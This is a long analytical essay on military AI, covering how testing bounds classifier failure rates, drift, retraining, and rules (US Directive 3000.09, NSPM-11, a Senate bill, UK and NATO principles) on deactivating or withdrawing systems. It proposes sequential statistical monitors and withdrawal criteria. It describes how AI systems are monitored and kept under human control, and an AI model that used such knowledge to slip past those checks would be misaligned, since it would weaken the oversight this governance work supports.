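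The two sides are closer than they appear, because the ICRC does not ask for a reason for every output. It compares autonomous weapons to guided munitions, whose users need to know whether a munition steers by GPS, which false signals can mislead, or by laser, which smoke can block. Training can provide that sort of knowledge, and Wood's handlers would have it. But with a learned target recogniser, knowing the sensor is not enough, because nobody wrote down which features of the image make something a target. The two sides still disagree about whether a record of good performance can make up for not knowing those features.

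William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raises the main doubt in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He warns that a system may get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic with disastrous results. Shaya's radar networks, for example, scored well on familiar scenes partly by recognising the background. Wood might answer that we trust people even though they are opaque too. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, but argues that investigators can usually identify and learn from them, which may be impossible with an AI system.

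Weapons reviews are the place to settle such doubts. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers normally consider only the circumstances in which the force intends to use the weapon, and new circumstances require new legal advice. For AI systems, Boothby wants testers to reproduce the data and tasks the system will handle, and to check that it reliably alerts the operator when it malfunctions. States may also need to set minimum levels of trustworthiness for different uses. A commander could then assume that the system was lawful within the limits set by the review. But UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, noted that it was unclear how to measure or enforce minimum levels of trustworthiness.

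### What 300 flawless trials prove

Testing can at least put a limit on how often a system fails. If a classifier fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A classifier that failed 1 time in 100 would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect record. After 300 flawless trials, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For other numbers of trials, the limit is:

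highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials.

| Trials without failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the classifier fails once, testers need 473 trials in total to support the same 1 percent limit. No number of trials can show that a system never fails. That matters for the decision to use a nuclear weapon, where Boothby thinks a state might require absolute confidence.

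Whether an error rate of up to 1 percent is good enough depends on the use. A classifier that labels 2,000 vehicles a day could make up to 20 errors a day. This would hardly matter when counting lorries in a depot, but could be intolerable when choosing targets.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 285 of the 300 images show desert and 15 show snow, only 15 trials test the classifier in snow, and it could still fail there almost one time in five. The trials must also be independent. If the 300 images are ten pictures each of 30 vehicles, and the classifier gets all ten pictures of a vehicle right or wrong together, the images count as only 30 trials.

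Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a supplier submits five versions that each fail 1 percent of the time, there is about a 22 percent chance that at least one will pass 300 trials by luck. A buyer who sees only the successful test will overrate the system, so the contract should require the supplier to report every attempt.

### When the test result expires

Drift can make a correct test result useless within weeks. Suppose a classifier fails 1 percent of the time in its tested conditions, but a tenth of its new images are taken in snow, where it fails 20 percent of the time. Its overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percent, almost three times the tested rate.

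An enemy who chooses the conditions can make a classifier fail far more often than it did in testing. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 300 defeats the classifier. Testers who pick 300 patterns at random have about a 37 percent chance of missing every such pattern. On average, their tests would show a failure rate of only a third of 1 percent. But if the enemy finds such a pattern and puts it on every vehicle, the classifier fails every time. The ICRC calls autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of such deception.

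Wood's proposal that handlers try to break the system is a sensible response. A tester who looks for the bad pattern is more likely to find it than one who samples at random, though a deliberate search cannot produce a failure rate. Explanations can also show testers where to look. When Mital and colleagues averaged their heat maps, they found that a hot bonnet made their detector mistake an SUV for an armoured vehicle. A tester who knew this could film civilian cars with hot engines and measure how often the detector failed. Using explanations this way does not require the operator to read a heat map in combat.

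Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because they tested a model that the force no longer uses. Some of that evidence may carry over if the change is small, but a correction for snow can introduce errors in the desert, so testers have to check both. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can complete a full review. If a range can run 30 trials a day, a 300-trial test takes ten days, so a supplier that releases a new version every week would replace each one before its test was finished.

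A weapon that keeps learning during an attack is the extreme case, because nobody has tested the version that strikes. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Wood leaves them out of his argument but cites two legal scholars, McFarland and Assaad, who hold that learning in operation calls for a much stricter review but does not make a weapon illegal by default.

### Where the dog comparison breaks down

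A dog gives its handler cues. Buddy, for example, sniffs faster and more frantically when he knows food is near. A classifier that is about to label a bus as a launcher may give no cue, and may show a confidence score of 0.95. Without cues, familiarity is little more than an informal series of trials. An operator who has watched the classifier label 300 objects correctly has no stronger evidence than the testers had, and has weaker evidence if most of those objects were on the same few roads.

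Wood concedes that familiarity with an animal may not directly make it predictable, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, or they could dull the handler's instincts. Wood thinks only thorough research on real teams can settle which.

Another difference is that many machines can run the same model. Suppose each of 50 dogs has a 1 percent chance of attacking a harmless stranger, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all 50 will attack is practically zero. But if 50 drones run the same model and the enemy finds a decoy that fools it, all 50 can fail at once. Wood recognises this danger and the danger of poisoned training data, and concludes that handlers must supervise networked systems much more closely than dogs. Handlers would also have to share reports quickly, because one who sees a drone fail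 cannot tell whether the fault is in that drone or in all 50.

Software can change overnight, while a dog's character rarely changes. A handler who has spent months learning that a model struggles with netting may distrust its correct labels after an update fixes the problem, or may miss a weakness the update introduces. Wood wants handlers to have some say in how engineers retrain a system. Handlers would also need practice with each new version, or a promise that the version will stay the same for the whole deployment. Wood holds the handler responsible for what the system does, and it would be hard to blame a handler fairly for an error introduced by an update the night before.

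The proposal suits some systems much better than others. A small unit could help train the recogniser on its own drones. Maven has far too many users for all of them to help train its models. A force that buys a language model usually receives it after the developer has trained it, so its staff could only help adjust and test it afterwards.

Soldiers who bond closely with a machine may also risk their lives to save it. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One suggested remedy is for the handler to bond with the AI program and treat each machine that runs it as expendable.

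Familiarity probably helps, but Wood does not measure how much. A force could find out by having one group of analysts spend two weeks trying to break a classifier while another spends the same time using it with explanations. Both groups would then work in unfamiliar conditions, and the organisers would count the planted errors each caught.

### Plans and forecasts

Testers have no correct answer to compare a plan with. *From Reliability to Fit*, the 2026 Army War College article, distinguishes puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which do not. Identifying a tank is a puzzle, while working out what an enemy commander intends and how best to respond is a mystery. A plan may fail even though it was the best available, and a successful plan may rest on a chance correlation.

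Forecasts are somewhat easier to test. If a tool forecasts a 70 percent chance of an ambush on the river road tomorrow, testers will know within a day whether it happened. One quiet day proves little, but over many forecasts testers can check the percentages as they would a classifier's confidence figures. However, a commander who sees such a forecast will probably use another road, and then nobody finds out whether the enemy would have attacked. The United Nations University article *From Black Box to Watchtower* objects to models that forecast conflicts as probabilities without explanation. That objection is stronger when acting on a forecast prevents anyone from testing it.

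Nobody sees what a rejected plan would have achieved. Suppose convoys arrive on time 80 percent of the time by the river road and 60 percent by the hill road. A force would need to send about 80 convoys along each road, in similar conditions, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No battalion will do that, and the enemy would change over the course of 160 convoys.

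Testers can still look for absurd behaviour, for example by raising the ambush risk on the river road and checking that the tool does not become more likely to choose that route. Such tests can reveal bad planning tools, but they cannot show that a sensible-looking plan is good.

*From Reliability to Fit* proposes judging the whole team of people and machines by how well it fits its surroundings. Staff would repeatedly check whether the team represents the situation accurately, produces plausible explanations and revises them after feedback. The article compares the team to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. Fit is a reasonable standard for a headquarters that makes similar decisions for months. It is less useful for the first decision of a war, when there has been no feedback, and the article doesn't specify how poor the fit must be before staff should stop using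 a tool. Staff would also still need explanations, since they can't judge whether the reasons for a plan are plausible without seeing them.

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) consider plans that no commander can understand. In 1863 the Union general Ulysses Grant left his supply lines to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman obeyed despite thinking the plan reckless, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect the best AI plans to look equally strange. They cite AlphaGo, a program whose most famous move looked like a mistake to Go masters until it helped win the game. An explanation of such a plan might be comforting but false. But commanders who reject every plan they don't understand may lose to an enemy who accepts some of them.

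One proposal is to borrow a safeguard from artillery, which fires only when independent calculations of the firing data match. Several independently developed AI systems would study the same problem. If they agreed, their plan would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate.

Gunnery, however, relies on well-understood physics, and AI planners may share the same mistakes. Suppose each of two planners endorses a bad plan 20 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will endorse it 4 percent of the time. If half of each planner's errors come from the same outdated intelligence, both will endorse it about 11 percent of the time. Requiring agreement may also block the most original plans, because other systems are least likely to propose them. And when the planners disagree, a commander who cannot understand any of their plans has little basis for choosing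 between them.

The historical comparisons don't support blind acceptance either. AlphaGo's developers could test it over many games, each with a clear winner. Sherman knew Grant and could question him. People also remember Vicksburg because the plan worked, and have forgotten many reckless plans that failed.

### Which systems need explanations

Neither side discusses every kind of system, so some entries in this table extend its reasoning.

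| System | Wood's view | Foreseeability view |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive gun with written rules | Dispensable, because training makes it predictable | Needed only as general knowledge of its sensors and target rules |
| Image classifier with an analyst | Useful to engineers, of limited use to the analyst | Useful in the review and for verifying a target |
| Autonomous weapon with a learned target recogniser | Useful before and after missions, useless during them | Needed before launch, because the user must foresee every possible strike |
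| System that scores people | Useful to engineers, secondary to a skilled handler | Needed, because an officer must verify that the person is a lawful target |
| Planning tool | Useful, but secondary to staff who know the tool well | Needed where staff must judge expected harm to civilians |

The two views agree on most important points about the defensive gun. For the image classifier, Wood's view fits the experiments reasonably well, provided the analyst has time to examine the picture. A force could omit explanations from the analyst's screen if it tested the classifier in the conditions where it is used and retested it after each update.

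The legal view is more convincing for an autonomous weapon with a learned recogniser. Nobody can correct a misclassification after launch, and a good test record covers only the conditions tested. The user needs to know which features the recogniser depends on so they can keep it away from places where civilian objects share those features. If engineers cannot identify those features, tight limits on area, duration and target type can reduce the conditions testers have to cover. The ICRC recommends such limits in any case, and would allow these weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

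Testing is a much poorer substitute for explanation when a system scores people or recommends plans. A force may never learn whether a person it killed was a militant, so it cannot calculate a reliable failure rate. An operator who never sees the right answer also cannot learn what kinds of mistakes the system makes. For a plan, there may be no right answer to compare it with. In both cases the operator has to judge the output by the facts and reasons behind it.

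## What do current rules require about stopping or withdrawing a system?

Most published rules require that people be able to stop a military AI system, but few specify when someone must stop it. Many also apply only to weapons, so they may not cover planning tools or software that scores people.

Commanders can stop using a system even when no rule requires it. In 2003 the Air Force in effect took the Patriot out of the Iraq War by denying its crews authority to fire without approval. But a rule can make stopping a system a duty and name the person responsible.

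### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It provides for stopping or restricting them in several situations.

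| Situation | Who must act | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon can't finish an engagement within the intended time, area or other limits | The weapon itself | End the engagement or get new input from the operator |
| A deployed AI system behaves in an unintended way | Nobody named | None, but people must be able to disengage or deactivate it |
| The design or the surroundings change | The service that owns the weapon, with Pentagon testing officials | Work out whether it needs more testing |
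| A modified autonomous weapon differs substantially from the approved one | Three senior officials | Review it before development and again before fielding |
| A planned use does not fit the weapon's design, testing or approval | The combatant commander, who runs operations in a region or field | Do not use it that way |

Only the limits on time and area stop a weapon without a person deciding to stop it. For example, a drone that has 40 minutes to search a valley must break off or get its operator's input if it can't finish in time. But those limits won't stop it if it misidentifies a bus in the valley as a launcher in the tenth minute.

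The directive requires the ability to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't require anyone to use that ability, even after repeated wrong strikes. If a weapon is designed for operator supervision, the operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon fails. The directive also allows for autonomous weapons without that supervision, and it is less clear how anyone would deactivate one after losing contact with it.

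The directive gives no number for "unacceptable" either. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. A Pentagon under secretary must oversee research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the drafters evidently expected the numbers to come later, from another source.

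The requirements for operator understanding are more specific. The interface must be clear to a trained operator, for example by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such an interface might have prevented the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, which began with a misunderstood order. Training must cover what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, including under enemy action.

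None of this gives the operator a right to an explanation of a particular output. The directive does require that "relevant personnel" be able to inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data, to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a mistaken engagement, but those personnel could be engineers or test staff. If an operator can't find out why a drone labelled a bus as a launcher, that doesn't necessarily breach the directive. The directive is close to Wood's position, since it relies mainly on testing and training to prepare the operator.

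### When the surroundings change

Suppose testers evaluated a drone's launcher recogniser only in the desert, and a unit then takes the drone into snow. The combatant commander must use weapons consistently with their testing and approval. This ought to keep the drone grounded until it has been tested in snow, provided the approval was written narrowly enough. If the approved use is "armoured vehicles, day and night", a commander could reasonably think that snow is included.

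The service that owns the drone must also monitor the drone's surroundings for changes that call for more testing. Before fielding, the senior officials must confirm that monitoring also covers changes in data and use. This is a sensible requirement and the directive's main defence against drift. But when monitoring finds a problem, the directive calls for more testing and does not require the service to withdraw the weapon in the meantime.

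Suppose the new test takes ten days, the unit sends out five drones a day, and the recogniser fails one time in five in snow. About ten drones will fail before the test is finished. The commander could suspend the drone on the first day, but would be using general authority.

The directive puts more emphasis on repair. Before fielding a weapon, a service must show that it can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Software changes then need enough testing to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. Senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

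These steps are reasonable, but the new review applies to the repaired version and can delay it, which gives a service an incentive to leave the faulty version in the field or describe the repair as minor.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by intercepting urgent or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt. The directive's other requirements, including those on testing and deactivation, still apply to exempt weapons.

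It is less clear whether the directive covers decision-support systems. It covers a classifier built into a weapon to identify or rank targets, even if an operator makes the final choice, but excludes systems that "are not weapon systems." Coverage of a targeting platform such as Maven therefore depends on whether the Pentagon counts the software as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This could extend the directive's rules on monitoring and deactivation to software that has no warhead but strongly influences who is killed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

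### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. There appears to have been no public report of a new version by 2 December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known, though the Pentagon could have finished a revision without announcing it.

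The order worried some members of Congress. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a passage in which Gallego lists the ability to terminate a weapon's operation among the existing directive's safeguards.

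NSPM-11 covers all AI in national security, including planning tools and language models, so it is broader than the directive. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed".

Monitoring outcomes is a demanding standard. A force can monitor a classifier's operation by logging its labels, but to know the outcomes it must find out which vehicles were launchers. With a system that scores people, it may never learn the outcomes. Read strictly, the definition could mean that such a system is not controllable. The definition is much less strict about the response, because corrective action could mean anything from a software patch to withdrawal, and "as needed" leaves the choice to the agency.

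The memorandum's definition of robustness is also demanding, because a robust system must maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. A classifier that is accurate in the desert and poor in snow would seem to fail this test. But the memorandum does not specify the level, so an agency could argue that 70 percent accuracy in snow is enough.

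The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting, analysing and recovering from performance lapses and attacks on AI systems, but the phrase appears nowhere else in the document. A duty to carry out incident response could naturally have included a requirement for agencies to suspend a system after a serious failure. The classified annex that the memorandum orders may contain such a duty.

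NSPM-11 requires a training curriculum to keep staff up to date on the capabilities and limitations of advanced AI, but does not mention explainability.

NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. The framework that accompanied NSM-25 set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, including continued monitoring and training to help operators resist automation bias. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break", because the new memorandum emphasises testing, steerability and controllability.

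Shanahan is right that the aims are much the same. EPIC's objection is about the instructions for meeting them, which operators and test officers depend on. NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. If the new policy and methods are as detailed as the old framework, the change will matter less than EPIC fears.

### A bill in the Senate

Congress could put much of the directive into law, where a defence secretary could not change it alone. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would require that operators keep a means to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". The directive requires this only for unintended behaviour, so the bill would also cover a system that works as its commanders intended but strikes people it may not lawfully attack. Neither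 the bill nor the directive obliges anyone to use the means.

The bill's most important new feature is a three-year limit on each verification. Officials would have to verify a system before development and again before fielding. When the verification expired, a fielded system would need a new review "as if it had not been deployed". Systems would therefore be reviewed even if nobody had complained about them, which is valuable because operators rarely learn of a classifier's less obvious errors.

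It is unclear what would happen to a system whose verification had lapsed. Since a new system can't enter service without verification, the phrase could mean that an old one must stop operating until it passes again. It could also mean only that the review should be as thorough as the original. A sentence suspending the system on the expiry date would remove the ambiguity.

A supplier that releases a new model every week would produce about 156 versions in those three years. The bill would treat a "substantially similar" variant of a verified system as verified. Each version may differ only slightly from the one before, yet the last may have little in common with the one officials examined, so reviewers would need to compare every version with the original.

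The bill repeats the directive's requirements for clear interfaces and for training in a system's limitations. Its passage on interfaces omits the directive's requirement for transparent feedback on system status, although operators need that feedback to know when to deactivate a system. The bill also sets two "levels of human judgment", defined by how much harm a failure could cause, but does not describe what the person has to judge at either level.

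The bill is meant to cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which would bring in decision-support software. But it copies the directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapons, and a lawyer could argue that this excludes the same software. Supervised weapons that intercept urgent or massed attacks are also exempt from all the bill's main requirements, including the one on deactivation, while the directive exempts them only from senior review.

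Under one exception in the bill, the defence secretary could field a weapon without continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives that people supervise, provided no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. The other American texts include no such comparison. The same comparison could also guide withdrawal, by checking whether a system in service is still safer than its fallback, but the bill does not use it for that purpose.

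Congress was considering other proposals at the same time. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A requirement for human authority would not by itself establish when a system has become too unreliable to use, and a person with full authority over a strike could still depend on a faulty label.

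### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

The British Ministry of Defence gives understanding more prominence than the American directive does. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts into practice five ethical principles published in 2022. Under the Understanding principle, the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. The American directive calls for operators to understand the interface and the system's limits, while the British principle also covers the outputs, so an analyst who could not make sense of a classifier's labels would have stronger grounds to object under the British rules.

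"Appropriately" is vague, so someone has to decide, among other things, whether an analyst must know why the classifier chose "launcher" or only how often such labels are right. The experiments on explanations are a reason to test analysts' understanding in practice, for example by checking whether they can spot planted errors, rather than asking them how well they feel they understand.

Another British principle, Responsibility, calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. This covers the years in service as well as the moment of use, so it could support withdrawing a system as well as disengaging it. Like the American texts, the principle does not specify how bad performance must become before either step.

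NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, governability, requires that people be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system when it behaves in an unintended way. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces. NATO also asks that AI applications be appropriately understandable and transparent. The principles leave each member to decide who deactivates a system, and a multinational headquarters could have difficulty if one country suspended a shared tool while another kept using it.

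The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding but contains a similar safeguard. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. For systems that keep learning or updating, states should check, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. A state that followed this advice would notice some failures early, but the declaration leaves the state to decide what to do about them.

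Binding international rules are not close to being agreed. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. The UN talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In 2023, the expert group in those talks agreed that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and train its operators. These limits contain the harm from a weapon that nobody can recall, but they do not specify when a state should stop using one that has repeatedly struck the wrong things within them.

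### Replacing Claude

The most prominent recent order to remove an AI system from American military use arose from a dispute over how the military could use it, not from its error rate. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons.

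Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials said they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, and that a private company should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. Amodei's reliability argument concerned a possible future use, and neither side claimed that Claude was failing at the work it already did.

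On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a firm from defence work. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude the company from its contracts.

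The war on Iran began the day after the president's order, and US forces kept using Claude for targeting, as the six-month phase-out allowed. The phase-out was practical for a contract dispute because staff needed time to move their work to another model. Six more months of use would have been very hard to defend if the model were being removed for a dangerous fault. A force that wants to be able to withdraw a model for poor performance needs a replacement ready much sooner.

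NSPM-11 later turned parts of this approach into general policy. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational need, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. This is the memorandum's only explicit order to remove anything, and it applies to a supplier's pattern of conduct. It might cover a company that kept delivering unreliable systems, because reliability is one of the policies, but it would not cover a single system that had become dangerous in snow.

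The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. A supplier that could switch off a targeting tool during a battle would have power over the operation and would be an obvious target for enemy hackers. But a supplier may also be the first to learn of a serious fault, perhaps from another customer who uses the same model. Under this policy, it could warn the Pentagon but not shut the system down itself. NSPM-11 neither requires the supplier to give that warning nor sets a deadline for the Pentagon to act on it.

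## When should a system be withdrawn, and who should decide?

A unit that depends on an AI system can usually find a reason to delay withdrawing it. A force should therefore decide, before the system enters service and anyone is waiting for its output, which conditions will require its withdrawal. Current rules mostly do not specify those conditions.

No published standard seems to fill this gap. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the threshold for retesting, rolling back or decommissioning a system was still unresolved. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traced an imaginary targeting programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. It found no standard criteria for drift, so the programme's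 managers could not be sure when declining performance required them to step in.

Other guidance asks organisations to write their own criteria and supplies no figures for them. The Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, calls for a retirement plan with conditions under which a system automatically leaves service. The US standards institute NIST says someone should be responsible for deactivating systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST also suggests metrics for that decision, according to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) recommends that states publish the error rates and confidence thresholds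 they will accept from suppliers.

### Eight criteria

A system can be withdrawn from some uses and kept in others. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes five decisions: deploy, restrict to stated conditions, escalate to a higher authority, remediate, and stop. If a classifier fails only in snow, restricting it to other terrain may be enough.

Each criterion in the table is a reason to suspend at least the affected use. "Published" means a source proposes the criterion, though not always for armed forces. "Inferred" means the criterion follows from how these systems fail.

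| Criterion | Threshold | Likely false alarm | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate above the approved limit | A running score of 2.89 | Bad luck, or reviewers who misjudge correct outputs | Published, with inferred figures |
| Confidence scores that no longer match results | 82 or fewer right out of 100 shown at 90 percent | Chance, when testers make many comparisons | Inferred |
| Operators do worse with the system than without it | A clear loss over about 900 cases each way | Harder cases in one group, or users who are still learning | Inferred |
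| Use outside tested conditions | The first planned use | A harmless difference, such as a slightly higher altitude | Published, with an inferred threshold |
| A serious failure nobody can explain | One wrong strike or near miss | An ordinary error of a known kind | Partly published |
| Loss of the means to intervene | One failed stop command | A brief radio dropout | Published |
| Suspected tampering | Software that differs from the approved copy | A genuine update with faulty records | Inferred from published warnings |
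| An untested model update | Any change outside a pre-approved list | A trivial fix | Published |

### A running score for errors

Suppose a force considers a 2 percent error rate acceptable for a classifier and a 5 percent rate unacceptable. It tolerates a 5 percent risk of suspending a sound classifier and a 10 percent risk of clearing a bad one. A sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for factory quality control, turns those four choices into a running score.

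The score starts at zero and changes with every checked output, meaning one whose correctness somebody has established. The change is the logarithm of how much likelier that result would be at a 5 percent error rate than at 2 percent:

error: ln(0.05/0.02) = +0.916

correct output: ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.031

The tolerated risks set the two limits:

suspend at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

clear at ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

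From a starting score of zero, three errors add only 2.75, which is too little to trigger suspension. Four errors within the first 28 checked outputs can trigger it, because 4 × 0.916 − 24 × 0.031 = 2.92. If the fourth error comes later, the score stays below the limit unless a fifth occurs by the 59th output. A classifier that makes no errors is cleared after 73 outputs.

By the usual approximation, it takes about 146 checked outputs on average to reach a decision on a classifier with a true error rate of 5 percent, and nine times in ten the decision is to suspend it. If snow raises the error rate to 20 percent, about 20 outputs are enough.

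Monitoring has to continue after a classifier passes, so the score resets to zero and the test restarts. Each round carries the 5 percent false-alarm risk. A sound classifier takes about 164 outputs per round, so the test would wrongly suspend it about once in 3,300 checked outputs. At 20 checks a day, that is roughly twice a year, which may be too often for a system that protects a base.

Checking an ordinary significance test after every result would produce many more false alarms. In a simulation in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), two standard tests applied this way produced 64 and 57 false alarms, while a sequential test produced none. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a sequential test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts.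 The tighter guarantee probably makes it slower to detect a real fault.

Medicine has used such scores to monitor rare harms. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) explain that rare adverse events need cumulative monitoring instead of an annual review. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies a version of Wald's test to heart surgery records and to those of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of his patients. This version adjusts for risk because a surgeon who takes the hardest cases will lose more patients.

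A force could adjust for weather in the same way. If testers expect 10 percent errors in fog, an error might add 0.80 to the score instead of 0.916, and a correct output might subtract 0.147 instead of 0.031. The adjusted score would show whether the classifier is doing worse than expected in fog, but not whether a 10 percent error rate is good enough for choosing targets.

The limits also have to stay fixed. Richard and colleagues warn that if a monitor keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, a slow decline can fail to trigger an alarm.

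### Why strikes rarely supply checked results

Every monitoring system needs a criterion, data and a statistical procedure, as *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) sets out. For targeting systems, the hardest part is getting the data. A photograph taken after a strike may show a burnt-out vehicle but not whether it was a launcher. Investigators often can't reach enemy territory, and the blast may have destroyed the evidence. When the system wrongly passes over a target, there is no strike to investigate.

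Suppose a unit carries out ten strikes a day based on a classifier's labels and learns whether the label was correct for one of the ten. If the true error rate is 5 percent, the test would take about 146 days to give a result. By then the unit would have carried out 1,460 strikes, about 73 of them on the wrong target.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and notes that the British directive JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate". The sequential test could be used to set that rate. To expect a verdict within a week, the unit needs about 21 checked outputs a day.

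Most of those would have to come from sources other than strikes. Drones could fly over vehicles whose identity the force already knows, or ground teams could confirm a random sample of labels. The sample must be random, because analysts who check only the labels they doubt will overestimate the error rate. Tests on known vehicles are also limited, because those vehicles probably lack the enemy's latest camouflage. Some answers will come late, so the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group advises developers to record a model's outputs and evaluate them afterwards.

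Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one correct label in 100 as an error, a classifier with a true error rate of 2 percent will appear to have an error rate of about 3 percent. The risk of suspending it in a single round then rises from 5 percent to roughly 30 percent. A second reviewer should therefore confirm each apparent error before it is counted.

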